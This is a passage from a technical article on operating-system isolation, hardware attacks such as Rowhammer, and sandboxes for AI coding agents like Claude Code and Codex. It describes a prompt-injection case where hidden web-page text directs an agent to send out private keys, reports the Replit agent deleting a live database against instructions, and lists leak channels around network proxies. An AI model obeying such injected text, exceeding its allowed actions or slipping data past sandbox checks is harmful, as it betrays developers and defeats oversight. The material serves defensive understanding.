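VMScape, the slowest of these attacks, is still fast enough to steal a small secret. SC Media reports that it could expose a disk encryption key within 128 seconds, enough time to read 4,096 bytes. The whole attack took less than 13 minutes, with 98.7% accuracy and a success rate of 43%. If 98.7% of bytes are correct and the errors are independent, an attacker would read a 32-byte key correctly about two times in three, and could read it again after an error.

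### Rowhammer: changing memory without writing to it

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge slowly drains away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. To read from a row, the chip has to activate it, which slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Kim and colleagues described this effect, now called Rowhammer, in 2014.

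The attacker's process reads only memory it is allowed to read, so the page tables don't block it. But the row of memory that changes may belong to another process or to the kernel. No one disputes that this breaks premise 5, because memory is supposed to keep a value until something writes a new one.

Page tables are a particularly valuable target, and they are stored in the same chips. Suppose the entry for a text editor's buffer points to physical page 0x7D0000, and the editor may write there. If bit 15 of the entry flips, it points to 0x7D8000 instead, with the same permissions. If that page contains one of the editor's own page tables, the editor can change the table as though it were text. It can then give itself access to any physical page, including the kernel's, so premise 2 fails without a bug in the kernel.

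Most flips would be less useful to an attacker. On a machine with 16 GB of memory, 22 of an entry's 64 bits select a physical page within that memory, so roughly a third of random flips would redirect the entry to another real page, though usually not to a page table. In *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges*, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) made the kernel fill much of memory with page tables, so that a redirected entry was quite likely to point to one. This allowed an ordinary Linux process to take control of the kernel by exploiting what had looked like a reliability problem.

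Other attacks flip bits in the cached code of a program that runs as root, such as sudo. The result resembles that of Copy Fail, but no kernel code performs the write.

#### Defences and DDR5

Manufacturers added circuits that try to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. An attacker can sometimes get around these by working out which accesses the circuits miss. Meyer and colleagues did this for DDR5, the current standard for main memory, in *Phoenix*. Their attack has to stay in step with the chip's refreshes for a long time, and it corrects itself when it falls out of step. DDR5 therefore did not end the problem, though the result covers only some modules, and others may not be equally vulnerable.

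Better protection takes time, because a memory chip cannot serve ordinary requests from the rows it is refreshing. *MORDOR* (2026) proposes scheduling refreshes more flexibly to reduce this overhead. Engineers also have to allow for RowPress, a related effect in which keeping a row active for longer disturbs its neighbours. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) tries to reconcile what researchers measure in real chips with what physical models of the cells predict. Until researchers understand why the two differ, it is hard to be sure how much refreshing is enough.

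Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each block of data, typically enough to repair one flipped bit. It makes attacks much harder, but it may be unable to repair several flips in the same block.

#### Graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory and page tables. GPUHammer showed in 2025 that Rowhammer was practical in GPU memory, and in April 2026 three further attacks used Rowhammer to corrupt a GPU's page tables. One of them, GeForge, produced 1,171 bit flips on an Nvidia RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000, according to figures quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. An attacker cannot use most of these flips.

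According to *GPUBreach* (2026), from the University of Toronto, a bit flip is useful to an attacker only if it hits a page-table entry and the altered entry points to another page table. The vulnerable table must also lie between rows that the attacker controls. Nvidia's driver makes this difficult by keeping page tables together in separate 2 MB regions, so the researchers had to find out how the driver chose those regions and influence where it put new tables. They could then read and write any memory on the GPU, including other users' data.

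Getting from there to the main processor took another step, because an IOMMU limits the main memory that a GPU can access. The other two attacks could not reach main memory with the IOMMU enabled. GPUBreach stayed within the IOMMU's limits (The Hacker News, 2026). It altered the driver's data in memory the GPU was allowed to access, which triggered memory bugs in the driver and led to root access. GPUBreach is only partly a hardware attack, because a driver that treated data from the GPU as hostile could have stopped the last step. Markettos and colleagues found the same misplaced trust between drivers and devices in their work on network cards.

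According to CyberInsider, the researchers told Nvidia about GPUBreach on 11 November 2025, and Google later paid them a reward. OffSeq's *Three Rowhammer attacks targeting GDDR6* (2026), a summary of an article by the security company Kaspersky, recommends enabling ECC on GPUs that support it and considers this effective against all three attacks.

### How much these attacks matter

An attacker usually has to run code on the target machine before exploiting one of these flaws. Kaspersky considers that assumption unrealistic in much of the earlier research on virtual machines, because an attacker with malware on the host has already done the damage. VMScape is more realistic, since it starts inside a virtual machine that anybody could rent. An attack from an unprivileged process is also realistic, because the boundary exists to contain hostile processes. A web page may also be enough to launch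 an attack. Kocher and colleagues wrote a Spectre attack in JavaScript, which browsers download and run, and it could read the memory of the browser process running it.

The attacker also needs a vulnerable processor or memory module without the relevant fixes, and often an exploit adapted to that exact model. A Rowhammer attack works only if a bit flips in a useful place, and a stray flip may crash the machine first.

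Confirmed use of these attacks outside laboratories appears to be very rare. OffSeq's *VMScape attack* lists no known exploits in the wild, and OffSeq's summary of the GPU attacks describes them as complex and theoretical, with no need for emergency action. By contrast, attackers have used Copy Fail. The lack of reports is better evidence that Rowhammer attacks are rare than that leaks are, because flipped bits tend to cause crashes and ECC can record the errors it repairs. A process that steals data through a leak only reads memory and measures time, so it may leave nothing in the system's logs and could easily go unnoticed.

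Still, an attacker with a choice would normally prefer a kernel flaw to a hardware leak. Copy Fail gave root access directly, regardless of the processor. A leak gives the attacker data, which they must still search for a password or key, and then they must find a way to use it. As long as kernel flaws are as easy to find as OpenAI's October run suggests, fixing them protects an ordinary desktop computer more than improving its branch predictor would.

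Hardware flaws matter more where the software has a small attack surface, as on a cloud server that gives each customer a separate virtual machine, or a device that runs seL4. Better kernel code does little to stop attacks that exploit these flaws. Rust cannot prevent a memory chip from flipping a bit, and a microkernel's page tables are as exposed to Rowhammer as those of Linux. But separating services limits what Spectre can leak through each one, because a service can reveal only memory it can read.

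Hardware flaws also last longer than kernel bugs. A patch removes a kernel bug from every machine that installs it, but a flawed processor stays in use for years, and microcode can correct only some of its behaviour. Machines vulnerable to Meltdown still have the flaw in their processors, so their kernels must switch page tables on every system call.

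## What a process may do without crossing the boundary

If all five premises of the isolation argument hold, and neither the kernel nor the hardware has a flaw that matters, a process can do only what the kernel permits. But on an ordinary Linux, Windows or macOS machine, the kernel lets a process do nearly everything the user who started it may do. This suits a text editor, which has to open whatever file its user picks. It is riskier for an AI agent, because the user does not choose each of its actions.

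### A coding agent in a developer's account

With a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex, the language model runs in the cloud. A program on the developer's laptop sends it the conversation and runs the commands it proposes. OpenAI's Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex has a real user's permissions by default, so "it can do everything the user can do". Codex therefore adds a sandbox, a set of restrictions beyond those of the user's account.

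By default, an agent on Linux runs under the user ID of the developer who starts it, and so does every process the agent starts, such as a compiler or the `rm` command, which deletes files. When `rm` makes a system call to delete a file, the kernel checks that ID against the permissions on the directory that holds the file. The kernel has no record of whether the developer typed the command or a model proposed it.

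| What the agent can do | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|
| Delete the developer's projects, documents and photos | The developer owns the directories they are in |
| Read private keys and passwords stored in files | The developer's own programs need to read them |
| Send those keys to any server | Ordinary users may open network connections |
| Publish a new version of the developer's code | The agent can use a stored login token, and the kernel does not know what the token is for |
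| Add commands that run whenever the developer opens a terminal | The developer owns the terminal's startup file |

The agent still cannot alter the kernel's memory, replace the system's programs, or read another user's memory and private files. These limits weaken if the developer lets it run commands as root, because root can load new code into the kernel.

When many people shared one computer, these limits protected most of what mattered to each of them. On a laptop with one owner, nearly everything valuable is in a single account. The owner can reinstall the operating system in an hour but may have no other copy of their photos.

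An AI agent can do serious damage without any attacker. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The data was recoverable. The agent had working access to the database, so no access control had failed. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, and the database had no way to enforce it. A read-only login would have prevented the deletion, whatever commands the agent issued.

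### Authority that comes with the account

Ambient authority is authority that a process can use by naming a target, because the system applies all the account's rights automatically. When a text editor asks to open `notes.txt`, the kernel checks whether the user may open that file. The editor does not have to specify which right it is relying on or show that the user wanted this file opened. In contrast, when a process reads from file descriptor 3, it uses a descriptor that stands for one right to one open file.

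Ambient authority is dangerous when a program acts on input from someone who has fewer rights than the program. Hardy explains this in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output. Hardy's team also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored these in (SYSX)STAT, so the team gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX.

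The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file, and the operating system allowed this because of the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy, like the DemoOS kernel that overwrote its own code for Eve. The compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it. It was supposed to use the licence to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use when it asked to open a file.

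Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds problems with each:

- The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX. But somebody with proper access to that directory might legitimately want it there.
- It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL. But SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.
- The operating system could let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. Tymshare added a system call for this, but some programs soon needed more than two.

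The debugging output code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when somebody granted the licence, and finding the problem then would have meant checking every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's solution was capabilities, the kind of token that seL4 uses. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to (SYSX)BILL would have no capability for it to supply. Because each right would come with its own capability, the compiler could not use the wrong authority by accident.

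### Instructions hidden in a web page

An AI agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the model will read. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug described on a public web page, where an attacker has added instructions for AI agents, perhaps in white on a white background, to read the user's private keys and send them to a server. If the model follows these instructions, the kernel allows the access because a process with user ID 1000 is opening a file that belongs to user 1000. The attacker has then used the developer's rights without having an account on the laptop.

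Capabilities solve less of the problem for a language model agent than they did for the compiler. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so its programmers could have replaced the name with a token. A language model receives the developer's request and the web page as text in the same input, and it cannot reliably separate the authority of one from that of the other. Whoever wrote the text the agent is reading could therefore misuse any right it holds for its task. For example, if the agent may edit the project, a hidden instruction can make it add a security hole.

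Giving an agent only the rights its task needs still limits the damage. If it cannot open the key file, it cannot send the keys anywhere, even if a web page persuades it to try.

The same applies to software that the agent runs. Hardy points out that a user who runs a program gives it authority, which is also how Trojan horses work. When an agent installs a package, any installation script in it normally runs with the developer's full rights, even if the model behaved perfectly.

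### The confinement problem

An agent often needs to read private data to do its job, so the developer cannot withhold everything worth stealing. The developer can instead let the agent read the data but keep it from passing the data on. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) shows how hard this is.

Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, which is a program written by somebody else. The customer can already keep the service away from all other files. The remaining worry is that the service will leak the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign that it has done so. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

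- **Storage** that the service can write and its owner can read, such as a permanent or temporary file.
- **Legitimate channels**, such as the bill for the service. The owner must receive a copy, and the service could encode a few bits of data in the amount.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody intended for communication at all. A service can compute heavily for a while and then pause, and another program can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

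Some storage channels are hard to recognize. Suppose the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. A service that may only read the file can open it to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. An outside program can then try to open the file for writing, which fails if the signal is 1 and succeeds if it is 0. With two more files to keep the programs in step, the service can send any message without writing anything.

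Lampson's simplest rule is that a confined program must not call any other program. He called it impractical, because it would forbid even system calls, and sharing a processor can leak information without a system call. A weaker rule lets a confined program call others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The supervisor has to be trusted, so its developers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

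To block covert channels, the supervisor would have to make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Since this may be inefficient, Lampson suggested that a customer could accept some leakage and limit its rate. A rate limit protects large files better than small secrets. At one bit a second, a channel would take about 254 years to transmit a gigabyte, but it could leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes.

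Coding agents have much faster channels than that. An agent whose model runs in the cloud must send the model its input, and it may also need to download packages and upload code. Stolen data can travel through any of these legitimate channels. Blocking unknown servers helps a great deal, but an agent that is allowed to upload code to a public website can put a key in that code.

### Ways to narrow a process's rights

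Operating systems provide several ways to give a process fewer rights than its user has. Each depends on the kernel checking a different property of a request:

| Mechanism | What the kernel checks | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The process's user ID | Two programs in the same account |
| seccomp filter (Linux) | The system call's number and the values in its registers | Two files opened with the same call |
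| Landlock (Linux) | The file or directory, the operation, and the network port | Two servers that use the same port |
| Seatbelt profile (macOS) | Each operation against a list of rules | Proper and improper use of an operation that the rules allow |

#### Separate accounts

An agent with its own account cannot open the developer's private files unless the developer shares them. This protection uses the oldest rules in the system, but it takes some work to set up because the agent needs access to the project and the programming tools.

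Codex uses this method on Windows. According to Wiesen, OpenAI's first version for Windows ran commands in the developer's account and had no effective way to block their network access. It set environment variables (settings a process receives when it starts) to direct network traffic to an address where nothing was listening. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". Many programs follow these settings, but they are data in the process's own memory, and a process can ignore them and request a connection directly from the kernel.

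The current version creates two Windows accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. Firewall rules block all outgoing connections from CodexSandboxOffline. Because the operating system enforces these rules, a command cannot get around them by ignoring a setting. Setup requires administrator rights once, to create the accounts and rules.

Codex also starts each command with a write-restricted token, a record of the process's rights. Under this token, Windows allows a write only if both the process's account and at least one identity on a separate list have permission to write to the file. OpenAI puts an invented identity on that list and gives it write access to the project, so a command can change the project but not most of the other files its account can write to.

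#### System call filters

Linux has roughly 400 system calls, and most programs use only a small subset (Kerrisk, 2023, *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*). With seccomp, a process can give the kernel a filter, a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call the process makes. The filter can allow the call, return an error or end the process. Any process started later by the filtered process inherits the filter, and neither process can remove it.

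A filter examines the call number and the arguments in registers, but it cannot follow a pointer into the process's memory, where the name of the file to open is stored. It can therefore block all calls that open files, but it cannot allow `notes.txt` and block a private key. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that this limit also protects filters from the double-fetch problem, because they never rely on memory that another thread could change.

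Filters reduce the attack surface as well as the process's ordinary rights, because a process cannot exploit a flaw if it cannot make the kernel run the faulty code. Android's filter against io_uring works this way. Filters can also be more selective. Programs reach the encryption interface behind Copy Fail through a special kind of socket, which they specify with a number in a register. A filter can refuse that number and still allow normal network connections.

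The documentation warns that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox". The calls a filter allows can still do harm, and they expose a lot of kernel code. Filters are also hardest to write for programs with varied needs. A photo viewer might need only a few dozen calls, but a coding agent runs compilers, test suites, databases and whatever else a project uses. A strict filter would stop many of these programs from working.

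#### Landlock

Landlock controls access to the files themselves. Salaün (2025), in *Landlock*, describes its goal as restricting "ambient rights", such as access to the whole file system or network. A process lists the kinds of operation it wants to restrict, such as reading, writing or deleting files, and then names the directories where it will still need them. Once the process has applied these rules to itself, the kernel refuses those operations everywhere else. The kernel checks the rules after working out which file a name refers to, so Landlock avoids seccomp's problem with pointers.

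Landlock only adds restrictions. A process still needs the usual permission to open a file, so a program can safely use Landlock without administrator rights.

Its network rules are coarser. A rule names a port, the number that identifies a service on a server. An example in the kernel documentation, which AlmaLinux reproduces, lets a program connect only to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. This blocks many other services, but the program can still reach nearly every website, including one an attacker has set up to receive stolen keys.

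The rules have become more complete over time. In *Landlock* (Linux kernel documentation), the example for Linux 7.1 restricts only one network protocol, TCP, which carries most web traffic. The example for version 7.2 also restricts UDP, which a program could otherwise use to send data out. Both examples also restrict signals, so that a process in the sandbox cannot end a program outside it. *Landlock* advises developers to detect which rules the kernel supports and apply as many as possible, so the same program may have a weaker sandbox on an older kernel.

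#### Profiles on macOS

On macOS, a framework called Seatbelt lets one program start another under a profile, a list of rules about what the new program may do with files, the network and other programs. The kernel applies the rules to the new process and any processes it starts. Codex writes a profile to match the user's settings and passes it to a tool called `sandbox-exec`.

A profile has to cover messages to other programs as well as access to files. On macOS, one program can control another through Apple Events, which Anthropic blocks by default in the sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code. If a user allows Apple Events, a command in the sandbox can launch an application outside it and have that application do things the command is not allowed to do. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the application as the deputy. Access to Docker, a program that manages containers, creates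 the same problem on Linux, because a command could use Docker to act on the rest of the machine.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex combine these mechanisms in different ways. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from June, describe the following arrangements for agents on a developer's own computer:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
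|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at installation | Off | On |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly all the user's files | Nearly all the user's files |
| Files that commands can change | The working directory, a temporary directory and any that the user adds | The project and temporary directories |
| Network | No server until someone approves it | Off |
| What needs approval | Connecting to a new server, or running a command outside the sandbox | Changing files elsewhere, or using the network |
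| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Mechanism on Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Mechanism on Windows | None, except inside a Linux environment | Separate accounts and firewall rules |

The Claude Code column applies once the user turns on the sandbox. Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that uses some of the same kernel features as containers to start a process with a limited view of the file system and no direct network connection. Codex used to rely on Landlock instead (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*).

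Both agents protect some files inside the directories that they may change. Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, can run scripts automatically when a developer saves a new version. If a command in the sandbox could add such a script, the developer might later run it outside the sandbox without noticing. Claude Code therefore blocks changes to Git's scripts and settings, and also to its own settings, which a command could otherwise edit to give itself more rights. Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only, which also prevents an agent that deletes the project's files from deleting the saved versions.

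#### Controlling the network by name

Neither seccomp nor Landlock can allow one website and block another, so Claude Code uses a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections. On Linux, a command has no network connection except through the proxy, which checks the name of the requested server against a list of approved names. OpenAI offers a similar proxy for Codex, but it is off by default. If a user turns on network access without the proxy, commands can connect anywhere.

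The proxy does not normally examine encrypted traffic and relies on the server name the command supplies. Anthropic warns that a command might disguise a connection to another server, and that approving a broad site such as github.com can let data out. These are what Lampson called legitimate channels, and a list of approved names cannot close them.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox must restrict access to both files and the network. An agent that could write to any file might change a program that runs outside the sandbox and use it to connect to the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it could read.

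Both sandboxes let commands read most of the user's files by default, including files that contain passwords and keys. Programming tools therefore work without much configuration, but keeping those passwords and keys secret depends heavily on the network rules. Users can also block particular files. For example, a newer permissions system that OpenAI is testing lets them deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords (OpenAI's *Permissions*).

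Claude Code can also hide a key from a command that needs to use it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved server. The command therefore cannot leak the key, but it can still misuse it, because the proxy will also add the real key to a request to publish harmful code. In Anthropic's cloud version, a proxy for Git checks what the agent is doing, including which branch (line of development) it is changing, before adding the login token.

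#### Who approves the exceptions

Before Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands. People who approve commands all day may stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In the company's own use, the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts are more convenient and may lead people to pay more attention to those that remain, but the figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or users still approved.

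Both companies now also let a model approve some requests. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own staff must run Codex in a sandbox. When a planned action falls outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the action and the recent context. This agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has clearly authorized them. This saves people time, but the decision is still a model's judgement about text, some of which an attacker may have written, whereas the kernel's check on a file does not depend on how anyone explains the request.

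The protection also depends on settings that users can change. Both agents have a mode that removes most of the prompts, and in that mode Claude Code can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can change both behaviours.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow separate permission rules, so a rule that keeps shell commands from reading a file does not apply to the built-in reading tool. Add-on programs that give the agent extra abilities also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full rights. Anthropic's 2025 announcement claimed that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but its current documentation says,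 more accurately, that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running the whole of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox software.

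## Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

A developer can run a coding agent, and everything it starts, inside a container, a user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor, or a virtual machine such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker. Each looks like a separate Linux computer to the programs inside it. The three differ in which code has to fail before a hostile program can reach the host, the real machine and its kernel.

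| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the program's system calls | The host's kernel | The Sentry, a kernel written in Go that runs as a process | A guest kernel in a virtual machine |
| What must fail before the program reaches the host | The host's kernel | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through the few calls that the Sentry may make | The host kernel code that serves virtual machines, or Firecracker and then the sandbox around it |

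Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines all depend on the hardware, and none of them helps if a user gives the program a folder or key it should not have.

### A container shares the host's kernel

Programs in a Linux container are ordinary processes of the host's kernel. They seem to have a computer to themselves because the kernel puts them in namespaces, each of which gives a group of processes its own version of one kind of resource:

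| Namespace | What a group of processes gets |
|---|---|
| Process ID | Its own numbering of processes, which leaves out those outside the group |
| Mount | Its own tree of files and directories |
| Network | Its own network devices, addresses and firewall rules |
| User | Its own user IDs, and administrator powers that count only inside the group |

Container software combines namespaces, control groups that limit processor time and memory, and usually a seccomp filter. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter as the most important security boundary of the three.

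If the text editor from the earlier example runs in a container and opens `notes.txt`, the kernel looks for that name in the container's own file tree, so the editor cannot name a file outside it. The host's kernel then carries out the read as it would outside a container, using the page cache shared by the host and all containers. Namespaces limit what a process can name, but they do not divide the kernel's memory, so a process that takes control of the kernel controls all the containers.

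A stricter filter would expose less of the kernel but break some programs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, according to Agache and colleagues, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224. A company that runs containers for the public cannot know which calls its customers' programs will need. As gVisor's developers note, a general-purpose filter has to allow most system calls.

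Reports from 2026 differ on how well containers keep kernel exploits from reaching the host. A Hacker News post, *Dirty Frag*, describes using the kernel flaw of that name from inside a container to read the host's password file. A seccomp filter was active, but it allowed the calls involved. In Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends*, an engineer describes using a different flaw, Copy Fail, in a container on OpenShift, the company's container platform. The engineer became root inside the container almost immediately but could not get out to the host. Both reports can be right, because the flaws differ and OpenShift further restricts root inside a container, though one engineer's failed attempt is weak evidence that an escape is impossible.

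The security company Depthfirst has said that containers are "no longer a security boundary", according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. It cites 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That count is weak evidence because most kernel CVEs do not give an attacker root. OpenAI's 948 root exploits are better evidence. A container stops only the exploits that need something its settings block.

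### Why ordinary users can create namespaces

Creating most kinds of namespace takes administrator rights. A user who could rearrange the file tree at will might, for example, show a fake password file to a program that runs as root. User namespaces make it safe to relax this rule:

1. A process with user ID 1000 asks the kernel for a new user namespace.
2. Inside it, the process has user ID 0 and all of root's capabilities. Outside it, the process is still user 1000 and can open only that user's files.
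3. The process uses its new capabilities to create mount and network namespaces, which belong to the new user namespace.
4. When the process tries to change a network setting, the kernel checks whether it has the necessary capability in the user namespace that owns that network. It does for its own private network, but not for the host's.

Bubblewrap, the tool that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, can build a sandbox with user namespaces without needing root privileges. Without user namespaces, such a tool has to start with root privileges, and an attacker could gain them by exploiting a bug in it.

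The drawback is that ordinary users can now reach kernel code that used to be reserved for administrators. The kernel checks for the network administration capability before it runs the code that sets up firewalls and schedules network traffic. Any process can pass that check for its own private network, but the code still runs at level 0 in the shared kernel, so a memory bug in it can affect the whole machine.

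#### The net/sched flaw

CVE-2026-53264, a flaw disclosed in July 2026, is an example of the problem. It was in net/sched, the part of Linux that decides when to send network packets. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) traces it to two pieces of code that followed different rules for the same list.

One piece of code read the list under read-copy-update (RCU), a scheme that lets many threads read a list without waiting for one another. Under RCU, code that removes an entry must not free its memory until every thread that might still be reading it has finished. The other piece of code freed entries without waiting, so a reader could keep using an entry after its memory had been freed. This is both a race condition and a use-after-free bug. The fix makes the kernel wait before it frees the memory.

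This flaw let an unprivileged user become root, but only on systems that allowed such users to create user namespaces and had two other kernel options enabled. Lee Jia Jie found it during an internship at the Singapore security company STAR Labs and tested an exploit on a CentOS Stream 9 desktop. Lee had not worked on the Linux kernel before, and used AI tools to help find the bug and trigger the race more reliably. An AI system called KyleBot had independently reported the same bug, which had been in Linux for two to three years.

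Many other exploits create namespaces. In September 2026 Thomas Orgis, who works on high-performance computing at the University of Hamburg, searched the code of 21 newly published kernel exploits for the system call that creates them and found it in 17. A text search cannot show that an exploit would fail without the call, and Orgis described the method as guesswork. Still, Orgis considered the result enough reason to keep network namespaces forbidden to ordinary users on the systems concerned.

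Other administrators may find it harder to forbid user namespaces, because doing so can break the sandboxes in browsers and coding agents. Ubuntu compromises by letting only approved programs make full use of them. A sandbox can also create the namespaces it needs and then apply a seccomp filter that stops the program inside from creating more, so the program keeps the protection of namespaces without access to the kernel code that new ones would expose.

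Orgis's search also found four exploits that do not use the call, so restricting namespaces does not block every kernel exploit. Sometimes a container's own settings make an attack possible. Cybernews describes a flaw, found by the security company XBOW, that an attacker can exploit only with the network administration capability for the whole system. A user namespace does not provide that capability, but administrators give it to many privileged containers.

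### gVisor: a second kernel in user space

gVisor puts another kernel between the program and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, implements Linux system calls itself, along with memory management, signals and threads. The Sentry is a process, so it runs in user mode. When the editor reads its file, the following happens:

1. The editor executes SYSCALL as usual. A part of gVisor called the platform intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry. One version of the platform uses a seccomp filter to stop the call just after it enters the host's kernel, while another uses the processor's support for virtual machines.
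2. The Sentry looks up descriptor 3 in its own table of the editor's open files and makes the checks that a kernel would make.
3. The Sentry finds that it holds a descriptor of its own for this file, say number 27. It obtained this when the editor opened the file, from a separate process called the Gofer, which manages the container's files.
4. The Sentry makes its own read call to the host's kernel, using descriptor 27.
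5. The data goes into the editor's buffer, and the editor continues.

The host's kernel still reads the file, but it never acts on the editor's arguments. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry does not pass any system call straight through, so an attacker cannot send unusual arguments to a flawed routine in the host's kernel. The Sentry also leaves out many specialized features. Programs that need them will not work, but an attacker cannot reach flaws in the host's versions of those features.

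An attacker could look for a bug in the Sentry instead. Go prevents many memory errors, and gVisor's developers allow no C code in the Sentry and keep code that bypasses Go's checks in specially named files. An attacker who took over the Sentry anyway would control a process that can make only a limited set of host calls. By default, it can't open files or create network sockets, though some settings relax this. The attacker would then need a flaw in the host code behind the remaining calls. Agache and colleagues cite a study that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which suggests that a small set of common calls is much safer than the whole interface.

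gVisor's developers publish a record of serious vulnerabilities and whether gVisor would have stopped them. In August 2026 it listed 109, of which gVisor had blocked 105. They include several in net/sched and the flaw behind Copy Fail. Three more had required fixes in gVisor itself, and one was a processor flaw, against which gVisor offers little protection.

This record is useful, but it favors gVisor. The people who compiled it work on gVisor, and they chose mainly flaws in the Linux kernel, which gVisor is designed to protect. The record shows that attackers can rarely exploit flaws in the host's kernel through the Sentry, but it provides much less evidence about how many flaws the Sentry itself has.

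### Firecracker: a kernel for each sandbox

Firecracker is a program that runs small virtual machines, which its developers call microVMs. It works with KVM, the part of Linux that lets the kernel act as a hypervisor. Amazon built it for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers.

A guest kernel manages its own page tables, so the host confines it with a second set that the host controls. The processor translates every guest address twice. The guest's page table might translate the editor's 0x401234 to 0x7C0234, which the guest kernel treats as a physical address. The processor then looks up that address in the host's tables, which might translate it to 0x407C0234 in real memory. The guest kernel can write any entry in its own tables, but it cannot reach memory that the host's tables don't map.

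A file read now involves two kernels:

1. The editor executes SYSCALL, and the processor enters the guest kernel. If the data is in the guest's own page cache, the guest kernel copies it to the editor, and the read ends without the host's involvement.
2. If not, the guest kernel works out where on its virtual disk the data lies. It writes a request into memory that it shares with Firecracker, such as "read 8 blocks starting at block 70,000", and signals the virtual disk.
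3. The signal makes the processor leave the guest. KVM takes over and notifies Firecracker, which runs as a process on the host.
4. Firecracker checks that the blocks are within the virtual disk. It then reads them from the host file that stores the disk's contents, and puts the data in the guest's memory.
5. The guest kernel receives an interrupt and copies the data to the editor.

The host receives only block numbers and does not interpret the guest's file names, permissions or directories. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complex, and letting a guest use the host's file system would expose a lot of the host's code to the guest.

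Firecracker treats the guest kernel as hostile. An attacker who becomes root in the guest can send any request to the virtual devices, but Firecracker provides only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, which many systems use instead, can emulate more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust in 2020. KVM adds another 120,000 lines to the host's kernel.

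An attacker who breaks into the Firecracker process should still be confined by another sandbox. A program called the jailer starts Firecracker without root privileges, in its own namespaces, and able to see only the files it needs. A seccomp filter allows 24 system calls and 30 kinds of device request. However, a flaw in KVM could let an attacker bypass the jailer by taking control of the host's kernel directly.

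#### How the boundary has held

The Hacker News post also describes a test of Dirty Frag inside a Firecracker virtual machine. The attacker started as root with no filter, and so had more rights than in the container test. The exploit worked on the guest kernel, but every attempt to reach the host failed because the page cache it corrupted belonged to the guest. This is only an informal test of one flaw, but the result is what one would expect from the design. Copy Fail would also have stopped at the guest kernel.

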